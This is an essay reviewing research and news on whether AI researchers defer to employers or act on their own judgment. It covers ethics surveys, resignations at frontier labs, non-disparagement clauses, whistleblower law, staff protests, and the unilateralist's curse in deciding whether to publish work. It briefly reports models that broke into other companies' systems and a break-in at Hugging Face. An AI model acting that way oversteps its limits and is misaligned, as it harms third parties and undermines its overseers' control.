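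One engineer was told to round down the map coordinates of properties in a system that decided who could buy flood insurance. He realised this would wrongly deny some people cover and suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care. His manager scolded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit. Another engineer objected on privacy grounds to an app that tracked employees everywhere, and proposed switching the tracking off when they left the work site. His manager agreed with the privacy concern but rejected the fix as too much work.

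Neither engineer deferred, because both still thought they were right, but their managers controlled the product. Some people in the survey hid their disagreement and deliberately worked badly. One had to build a system for getting past spam filters and made it poor on purpose. That person was following their own judgement, but a manager who sees only poor work won't learn that anyone objects to the project.

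Engineers did better when the company had its own reason to agree. A machine learning researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop a system for identifying faces in favour of one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team didn't have enough people for the harder project. An engineer on hospital software instead told his manager directly that he wouldn't endanger patients by rushing an update and that the manager could write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered.

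Widder and colleagues found that the outcome of raising a concern depended heavily on how much of the business it challenged. Companies were often glad to fix a bug, but removing a feature was harder, and some concerns could be resolved only by ending a product. An employee of a payday lender thought his company's whole business was wrong, but saw no point in saying so because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

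A researcher at a frontier company who thinks nobody should build the next model is in a similar position to the payday lender's employee. The company can welcome objections to a missing safety test or a badly designed safeguard, because it can fix those problems and keep building the model. An employee may therefore win many small arguments and come to trust the company's judgement without ever testing whether it would give up anything important.

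Colleagues could make it easier or harder to object. One interviewee used the company directory to find like-minded people and start discussion groups. But several people said a friendly boss or attempts at bonding made it harder to speak up, and one found objecting easier when he worked remotely and felt less attached to his manager. Only one interviewee brought up forming a union, and he had tried to organise alone.

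Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their study leaves out everyone who never had one. IT Brew (2026) describes a broader survey by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which questioned 421 developers in 2024. More than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. It seems that many developers keep their own moral judgement and let the employer's decision stand. (Money and immigration status are often part of the reason.)

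### Whether a written code changes decisions

A professional code could in principle give an engineer grounds for challenging a manager's order. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the ACM code affects ethical decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked how they would respond. Some participants were first told to consider the code, and the rest were a control group.

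Their answers didn't differ significantly. Murphy-Hill, quoted by NC State (2018), thought it admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date, but said the team had found no sign that the code influenced developers' decisions.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If 84 people had seen the code and 84 had not, and opinion on a yes-or-no scenario had been evenly split, the difference between the groups would have been uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, though combining the scenarios would reduce this. The experiment also tested the effect of reading the code once, not of years of training under a code that somebody enforces, as in medicine.

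News stories may have more influence than general principles. In a follow-up analysis described by It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), participants who already knew a story about a particular bad practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such news may care more about ethics. Still, developers can learn from a story what a harm looks like, which an instruction to avoid harm doesn't tell them.

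*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) also argues that codes of conduct are poor guides for engineers, and proposes that development teams discuss ethics as part of their ordinary work. Engineers would concentrate on the choices within their control and accept constraints set at higher levels. This is sensible for the paper's own example, a team deciding how to keep birds off a property. But it leaves out the most important question about a dangerous capability, whether to build it at all, because people at a higher level have usually decided that before any engineer starts work.

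### When developers take the moral question on themselves

*Bright and Dark Imagining*, by Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues in the *Academy of Management Journal*, is the study that comes closest to testing what happens without an authority. They interviewed 64 AI developers and five executives in 2018 and 2019. None of the organisations had an established way of dealing with the consequences of AI, so developers had to deal with them on their own.

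About half of the participants mainly did what Hagtvedt and colleagues call bright imagining. They pictured the good AI would do, saw the harms as distant, and kept moral questions separate from the design. About 30% mainly did dark imagining, which meant picturing specific harms, feeling personally responsible for them, and building limits into the technology. Many participants did some of both.

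Surprises prompted both kinds of imagining. A developer whom Hagtvedt and colleagues call Barry trained a network to predict whether a drug would bind to a target, and was surprised and delighted to find that it was also sorting the drugs into groups. Technical surprises like this happened often and made the technology seem like magic. Josh, who worked on a health-care robot, had a different kind of surprise when he saw fear in users' eyes during his first test with them. He had been concentrating on accuracy and performance, but after the test he put user-friendliness first.

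Developers who mainly pictured a bright future expected policymakers, ethicists or managers to deal with ethics, and many wanted regulation. Since there was little regulation at the time, some made their own rules, such as refusing military or advertising work, and several favoured an off switch. These safeguards are weaker for a general model than for a fraud detector. Others may use a general model for military work even if its developer refuses such work, and an off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem and the switch still works.

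People who took responsibility tended to think they could understand and control what they were making. Harry, who worked on machine translation, said it seemed magical until he had taken it apart and improved it, after which it looked more like a machine. This is slightly worrying for frontier research, because nobody fully understands how the largest models work. The people who build them may find it harder than Harry did to see the harms as something they can control.

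Contact with outsiders seems to have mattered a great deal. Ellen, a professor, stopped seeing human-level AI as simply exciting after a discussion of ethics in a zoology professor's course. Adam moved into AI safety research after several experiences, including reading *Cat's Cradle*, Kurt Vonnegut's novel about a scientist whose invention ends the world, and a policy fellowship that showed him how little the government knew about AI. These accounts are self-reported, and someone who is already uneasy may be more likely to seek out a policy fellowship. Still, developers who talk only to other developers will have fewer chances for experiences like these.

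With no authority in place, about half of these developers mostly left the moral question to one they hoped would exist later, while about three in ten mostly took responsibility for it themselves. The sample wasn't random, and the split could easily be different now that companies have safety teams and published frameworks that employees can defer to.

### What former frontier staff describe

The evidence about frontier companies comes mostly from people who left them. Coxon had already told Booth about colleagues who were nearly resigned to the race. On 5 October 2026, *New York Magazine* published interviews with him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (Huxiu, 2026) summarised the interviews for Chinese readers. The eight left in different years and for different reasons, including concerns about loss of control and military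 contracts, and a belief that they could study AI's effect on jobs better from outside.

Coxon said that when he started, the job felt much like any other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but it seemed possible to leave the philosophy and strategy to others. He was clearly deferring to their judgement, though he was later willing to resign. Rotblat said something similar about most scientists on the Manhattan Project.

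Coxon decided to leave Anthropic after talking to its head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. As he remembers it, some of the people involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that society as a whole would take superintelligence seriously as it got closer, and had relied on some authority being in place before it was needed, but he learned that his colleagues were planning without one.

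Huxiu concludes that the eight already knew AI was dangerous, and in some cases joined because of it, but that they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. This would explain how a person can leave without becoming more pessimistic about the technology. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe from an unchecked race at 10% for years and stay because she expects her employer to stop in time. If she no longer believes that, she has lost her reason to defer to its judgement, even though her estimate is still 10%.

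Losing trust in OpenAI's leaders seems to have mattered more to Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there from 2022 to 2024, than new beliefs about risk. He said the leaders were very good at listening to everyone and agreeing with them, but then did nothing. He describes the companies' reasoning as a kind of moral debt, in which they gain power now by building the technology they fear and promise to use that power for good later. An employee who accepts this reasoning can keep deferring to the company for as long as it can put off doing the good it promised.

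But Coxon's account only partly fits Huxiu's conclusion. He also said that he had considered what the next models would probably be able to do and realised he might be truly afraid of them. He feared that a later generation would have research ideas as good as a person's and need hardly any direction. His belief about the risk was new, or at least much more vivid, and it took hold at around the same time as his trust changed. We can't tell from his testimony which of the two made him resign.

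Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic, so he could compare the reasons each gave its staff. He said people at OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks. People at Anthropic, he said, emphasised the danger but needed to see their competitors as evil, because the company had to race only if OpenAI and China were irresponsible. In Bandura's terms, OpenAI's approach minimises the consequences, while Anthropic's relies on advantageous comparison, in which people excuse an act by comparing it with something worse. Wu's description of Anthropic matches Zarkesh's complaint, but both men chose to leave the company.

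According to Coxon, Anthropic's employees argued a great deal and wrote essays disagreeing with each other. They called themselves "ants" and would move to a duller, less prestigious job if the mission required it. He said people could politely tell each other they were about to destroy the world and then hang up the video call. Open debate usually suggests that people are thinking for themselves, but it is weak evidence of this if everyone then goes back to the same work. Some of the employees, though, may have listened to the objections and found them unconvincing.

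Time pressure at the companies resembles the pressure to publish at universities, and it can lead even safety staff to follow the release schedule. Huxiu also describes an essay in *The Atlantic* by David Robinson, who was responsible for the safety reports on twelve of OpenAI's frontier releases. He wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one release to the next that they had little time to consider fundamental changes.

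Some people who stayed have made similar remarks. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time "if things are moving too fast", and that he wasn't sure (quoted in Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). If he meant this literally, one of the people best placed to judge the pace of development hadn't questioned it before September 2026.

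Nolan observes that Coxon's resignation, unlike earlier ones, drew public agreement from important staff who stayed. Colleagues may have made it easier for each other to speak, though they didn't persuade each other to leave. Hubinger has his own estimate of the danger, but an outsider can't tell whether he also judged for himself that Anthropic should keep building or left that decision to the company.

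People who quit are a poor sample of the staff at these companies. Employees who raised a concern and saw it dealt with had less reason to leave, and the article doesn't include interviews with them. It also leaves out employees who lost trust in their leaders but stayed, so the interviews can't show how often lost trust leads to resignation.

### Employers, peers and oneself

In ordinary companies, the employer usually decides what engineers work on but often fails to change what they think. At universities, supervisors and ethics boards have more influence over what researchers think, mostly because researchers assume that these supervisors and boards have already considered the risks. Frontier companies seem to have both kinds of influence, since they control the work and many employees also accept their account of why it is necessary.

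In a company with a strong shared mission, it is hard to tell whether researchers are following their employer or their peers. An Anthropic researcher who concludes that a careful company must stay at the frontier may have got this view from the chief executive or from the person at the next desk. If the two disagreed, employees who mainly trust each other could oppose a decision together, as Google staff did over Project Maven, whereas those who mainly trust the leadership would be more likely to accept it.

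None of these studies shows that the lack of an authority causes deferral, because none compares researchers who have one with researchers who don't. Some evidence casts doubt on this explanation. Health-care developers had federal laws to follow, and one team cited them as a reason to stop worrying. Academics had ethics boards and expected too much of them. A public authority over dangerous AI research might therefore change whom researchers defer to without making them more likely to think for themselves. That would still be an improvement if the authority examined the danger properly, but worse than having no authority if researchers relied on it for risks it never examined.

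Not all findings about ordinary products apply to dangerous capabilities. The academics often failed to ask about harm at all, which is less likely at a company that publishes a list of the catastrophes it fears. Josh changed his priorities because he could see that his robot frightened people, and the engineer who worried about flood insurance had been through a flood himself. But a researcher who makes a model better at automating AI research may not meet anyone it has hurt until it is too late to change the design. The difficulty of persuading a manager to give up a whole product probably applies best, since the dangerous capability is often part of what a frontier company is trying to build.

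## What refusing costs and what it has changed

Managers who agree to fix a bug will rarely give up a whole product, so a researcher who objects to the product itself may have to refuse the work or leave. What researchers lose by doing so varies widely, even among people who work side by side. The effects of their refusals are much harder to establish.

### Pay, shares and visas

Much of a frontier researcher's pay comes as shares that vest, meaning the employee gradually comes to own them over several years. Suppose a company grants an engineer $4 million of shares over four years. A quarter vest at the end of the first year, and the rest vest monthly. An engineer who resigns after eleven months leaves with no shares, while one who resigns after eighteen months keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million.

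Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so an employee can be rich on paper and still need a salary. Falling out with an employer in the months before a stock market listing can therefore cost an employee a lot of money. Fortune reported in November 2026 that a listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion and turn its staff into millionaires. A source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) said Amodei has worried that some recruits come for the money instead of the mission.

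Some employees say they wouldn't stay for the money. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Slashdot. He may well mean it, but a single resignation is very unlikely to improve the odds by a whole percentage point, so an employee who would accept that trade might still reasonably choose not to resign.

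Immigration rules make quitting harder for some researchers than for others. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. They can move to another employer, most easily another AI company, but can't resign and spend a year writing and giving interviews. Researchers who quit to warn the public are therefore probably more likely than their colleagues to have savings and a secure right to stay in the country.

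People who protest can also lose their jobs or be kept out of work for a while. Google fired about 50 people in April 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year. They would still be paid, but a year is a long time to be away from this field.

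But breaking publicly with an employer doesn't always ruin a researcher's career. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly over its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who resign normally lose only the shares that haven't vested. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares too if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales at which employees turned their shares into cash.

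Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company that April, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity, worth about $1.7 million, was most of what his family owned, and that he had been prepared to lose all of it.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. OpenAI also released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised not to criticize them.

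This case has the strongest evidence of any that resistance by AI staff changed what their employer did. OpenAI dropped the terms within days of their becoming public, after years of having them in place. But this was an easy concession, because OpenAI did not have to cancel a product or delay a model, and defending the terms would have been humiliating. Much of the pressure also came from a journalist with leaked documents, so one employee's refusal might have achieved nothing by itself.

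Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the clause could have kept people quiet, because no one could be sure they wouldn't be the first to lose theirs. Outsiders can't know what former employees would have said before May 2024 if they had been free to speak.

In a similar dispute in November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London objected to contracts that placed a lifelong restriction on criticizing the company. Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new recruits, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The staff want Google to change the old contracts too. Their request is reasonable, since a company that doesn't intend to use a clause loses very little by deleting it.

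British law already limits such clauses. A contract can't stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", which can include reporting a danger to people's health or safety. But a worker who goes to the press must meet stricter conditions than one who goes to the employer or a regulator, and few people want to risk a court case over whether they met them.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

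The signatories asked companies for four commitments. Companies should not forbid criticism about risk or punish it by withholding money staff have earned. They should let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert body. They should support a culture of open criticism. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

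The last commitment is the most contentious, because it leaves the employee to decide when the other channels have failed. An employee might help an attacker by publishing details of a model's weakness, or help a less careful rival by revealing trade secrets. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and they wanted public disclosure to be protected only until an adequate anonymous process existed. The compromise is sensible, but companies and their staff are likely to disagree about what counts as adequate.

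California's SB 53 has legally protected some of these people since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a breach of the act itself. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

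The protection is narrow in three ways. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes a person who tests models for hacking skill but not a pretraining researcher like Coxon. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. And the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, so the act does not protect a post on X.

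Other Californian employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but it covers only reports of lawbreaking. Federal law is similarly limited. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and the Dodd–Frank Act protects people who report breaches of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the commission about the company's agreements with staff. To do so, they had to describe an AI safety problem as a matter of securities regulation.

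Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI even when no law has been broken, and it would stop employers from making them sign that protection away. Until Congress passes it or a similar law, employees outside California who want to report such a danger have much less legal protection.

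In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). Korbak said it was his job to talk to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company told him it dismissed him because of the way he had communicated with METR.

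ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the letter the three sent to OpenAI's oversight bodies after they were fired. They wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, had removed sensitive details from his materials before sharing them. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

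Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 may not help much. All three researchers may well have been covered employees, but the act doesn't protect disclosures to a private evaluator like METR. As companies bring in more outside assessors, staff will need to know what they may tell them.

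### Project Maven

Google began working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage programme, in 2017, and most of its staff found out early the next year. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 people signed the letter, roughly one in twenty of the parent company's staff, and about a dozen employees resigned.

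On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Executives seldom admit a protest influenced them, so her remark is good evidence that this one did. The backlash included weeks of bad press as well as the petition, but the press would have had much less to report if employees had kept quiet.

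Google's new AI principles followed within a week. The company promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue other work with the armed forces. This gave the employees part of what they had asked for. That October Google also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. (It also lacked some of the security certifications it needed.)

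Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments, became a leading contractor, and in 2024 the Pentagon awarded it up to $480 million for a system that grew out of the project. Google's departure may have delayed the work, but nobody knows by how much. It let employees avoid contributing to drone warfare, at least for a time, but it did not keep AI out of drone warfare.

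Google's policy didn't last either. In December 2022 the company won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion across four firms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

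The promise lasted six years and eight months, which is a substantial achievement for a petition. During that time, a Google researcher who was asked to work on a weapon could cite company policy instead of personal conscience. But the company could withdraw the promise whenever it liked. By 2025, military work was more respectable in Silicon Valley, and many of the people who had signed the petition had presumably left Google.

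### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. At the end of February, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. By 27 February more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed, and others joined over the next few days.

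The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. This is the assurance game again. If Google and OpenAI would each hold firm as long as the other did, a public list of names could give each some confidence that the other would. But the people on the list didn't control the decision. Google's executives could see that hundreds of employees at the two companies wanted to refuse, but they couldn't tell from the list what Altman would do.

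The same night, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement preserved limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics replied that a contract for all lawful purposes would still allow any legal surveillance, and within days OpenAI added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the hurried announcement had looked opportunistic.

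Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over how the company went about its AI deal with the Pentagon. She called it a matter of principle, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

Google reached its own agreement in April, which allowed classified use for any lawful government purpose, according to The Information. The contract reportedly included a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Hundreds of Google employees had written to Pichai beforehand, asking him to refuse all classified work.

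Both companies therefore signed the kind of agreement that the letter's supporters had opposed, but with wording that echoed the supporters' two limits. The supporters may deserve some credit for that wording. But Altman had already said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits before he signed anything, and when OpenAI changed its contract, customers and lawyers were complaining as well as staff. The wording's value is also hard to judge, because employees without security clearance can't check how the Pentagon uses a model on a classified network.

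When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. An essay published by Brookings cites the revolt as a sign of AI researchers' unusual power, which it attributes to supply and demand, since losing staff can be fatal to an AI company.

OpenAI staff had much more bargaining power in the 2023 campaign than in the 2026 one. In 2023 nearly everyone joined and threatened to resign if the board refused their demands, and they had little to lose by leaving because Microsoft had offered them jobs. In 2026 the signatories at OpenAI were a small minority, and they didn't threaten to resign in their letter. Staff power doesn't always favour caution, however. Employees in 2023 had shares whose value depended on the company's survival, and they used their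 power to defeat a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

### The autumn of 2026

Coxon's post about his resignation had more than 170 million views within ten days, and dozens of people in the industry publicly supported him.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development, which some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers.

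OpenAI's spokesperson instead said that the company's positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had noticed the political backlash against AI, concluded that some regulation was coming, and set out to shape it in their favour.

All three explanations fit the timing, because the protests, the security incidents and the political backlash came within a few months of each other. The donation is the easiest to connect with the staff, since researchers had criticised that group. But Brockman might have decided, whatever his employees thought, that the money would do more harm than good in an election season.

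Officials in Washington give some support to the researchers' account. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a force in policy, and she writes that researchers had also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. These critics have no wish to flatter the researchers, but officials may find it convenient to blame a company's staff for a change of mind that its executives also wanted. A White House official, by contrast, told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner.

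David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, left after three and a half years. He argued in an *Atlantic* essay on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that frontier laboratories needed to be as rigorous as a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson mainly objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). Barnett and his co-founders credit the same practice with making language models easier to control. Both may be right about the past, because a method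 that works well while failures are small becomes reckless when one failure could do enormous damage.

OpenAI answered that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security practices. It let in outside assessors the following month, but Altman had promised that before Robinson left. Robinson's complaint was also much harder to satisfy than the one about Maven. An executive can end a contract with one email, but a company that agrees its culture is broken may need years to change it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has.

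When someone like Robinson leaves, the work he cared about can also suffer. The Next Web traces a series of such losses at OpenAI. The company had promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended that October when its leader resigned, and the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

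Jan Leike, one of the Superalignment leaders, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which suggests that the company had lost interest in the team's work while he was still there. Kokotajlo similarly told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. If they are right, the first two teams might have shrunk even if their leaders had stayed, though more slowly and with less publicity.

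### The pace of the industry

The people who resigned in 2026 mostly wanted AI development as a whole to slow down, and the evidence that refusals have achieved this is very weak. OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic delayed a large training run and later stopped releasing new advanced models. Coxon was asking for steps like these. But the companies took them after models had broken into other companies' systems and internal tests had alarmed staff and executives, so either company might have acted without any resignations.

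Also, a pause at one company slows the industry only if its rivals don't use the time to catch up. Some departures have probably sped up AI development. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has made the whole industry move faster.

None of these cases shows what would have happened without the protest. Comparing two companies that had the same kind of accident, only one of which faced a protest, would be misleading. People are more willing to protest where they expect managers to listen, and those managers might have changed course anyway.

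The known cases are also unrepresentative. When a researcher quietly turns down a project and a colleague takes it over, there is no public record, so failures are undercounted. Some successes go unrecorded too, because a manager who remembers the Maven petition may never propose another drone contract. Neither omission can be measured, and it isn't clear which is larger.

### Bargaining power and automation

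Some staff think they should act soon because they will lose influence over their employers. CNN reported the argument on 16 September 2026, and Slashdot quotes the main passage. The argument is that companies listen to researchers because they need them to build better models. As models get better at AI research, companies will need fewer people and worry less about threats to leave. A researcher who had recently left a top company told CNN that recursive self-improvement might "substantially reduce staff's bargaining power", since models could replace many of the staff.

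A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Let L be what a company loses when one researcher leaves, and let C be what it would cost to grant the protesters' demand. If n people make a believable threat to leave, a company that considers only money gives in when n × L is greater than C. Now suppose that AI can do a share a of each departing person's work. The company's loss falls to n × (1 − a) × L, so the number of people needed rises to

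n > C / ((1 − a) × L)

Suppose meeting the researchers' demand would cost the company $1 billion and each departure would cost it $10 million. Without automation, just over 100 researchers would have to threaten to leave before losing them would cost more than meeting the demand. If AI could do half of their work, just over 200 would have to. If it could do 90%, more than 1,000 would have to, which may be more researchers than the company employs.

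L is now large for some people. Curi reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top talent.

The decline may not be steady, though. A researcher who directs a hundred AI agents gets more done than they did alone, so L could rise before it falls. The argument depends on models eventually replacing researchers' judgement about what to try, as well as their labour. People who doubt this will happen soon have less reason to hurry.

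Researchers also have influence that doesn't depend on their labour. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so the company had little reason to fear losing his work, but his warning reached millions of people because he had worked there. Automation threatens this influence more slowly. But if a company eventually runs its research with fifty people instead of a thousand, far fewer people will be there to notice a problem and report it.

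The same deadline also gives employees a reason to stay. Axios found that some researchers think the time in which their expertise earns them a premium is running out, so this may be their last chance to make a fortune from it as well as to use it as leverage over an employer. Researchers with the most bargaining power therefore tend to risk the most by using it.

A company that expects to need fewer researchers next year can delay by setting up a working group or promising a review, then drop the matter once the researchers have less leverage. Google withdrew its promise about weapons even though its staff were still hard to replace. Researchers who think their leverage is running out would do better to use it to secure something an employer can't withdraw alone, such as support for a law or a binding contract with an outside evaluator.

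## Whether researchers judging alone make good decisions about release

A researcher may be able to publish a method or a trained model without anyone's agreement, whereas employees who want to change a company's plans usually need the support of many colleagues. Once strangers have copied the work, nobody can take it back. One researcher who misjudges a case can therefore decide for everyone, even if nearly all the others judge such cases well.

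### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some step without the others. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably see that and do nothing, but the harm still happens if just one of them misjudges it and acts. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harm to happen this way.

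Suppose ten laboratories each discover the same dangerous training method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing it would do more good than harm. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So there is a 65% chance that somebody publishes. With n laboratories and a probability p that each one misjudges the release, the chance is

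1 − (1 − p)^n

If each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does so is 41% with five laboratories and 88% with twenty. To reduce the risk to 10% with ten laboratories, each could be wrong only about 1% of the time, which is hard to achieve on a difficult question.

The problem in this example arises even though nobody is selfish or reckless, because the most optimistic judgement decides, much as the highest bid wins an auction. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, at least in the opinion of everyone who bid less.

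Bostrom and his co-authors also give a fuller model, in which each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one person alone will mistake the step for a good idea 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. If the true value were −3, the chance would be only about 1% even with ten people. The curse is therefore worst when uncertainty is large compared with the harm. Researchers disagree widely about what a new AI capability will do, so even a very harmful release could look good to someone.

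### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts could help, but researchers may not know who else has the same result, and telling others about a dangerous discovery may itself cause the harm. They may also still disagree after a long discussion.

A researcher who can't consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. Publishing makes a difference only if everyone else who could have published has held back, and their restraint is evidence that the release may be harmful. For example, say a release is as likely to be good as harmful, and each researcher independently judges it correctly 90% of the time. If one researcher thinks the release is good but learns that two equally well-informed colleagues thought it harmful, the first judgment multiplies the odds that it is good by nine, and each of the other two divides them by nine. The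 odds are then nine to one that the release is harmful.

People can make a rougher adjustment without knowing each other's verdicts, by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. Each of two people should require at least 0.54, and each of four should require about 1, where 1 is the standard deviation of their errors.

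They also suggest that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide whether to act, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because one person is as likely to err towards caution as towards action. More acceptable rules would be to follow existing laws and customs or to hold a majority vote. In the example of the ten laboratories, a majority would wrongly favour publishing in about one in 7,000 cases. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to imagine the result.

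### When the group is wrong

These calculations assume that people make mistakes independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and often have similar employers. If all ten laboratories relied on the same argument, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 10% instead of 65%. A vote would also go wrong 10% of the time, so it would not help.

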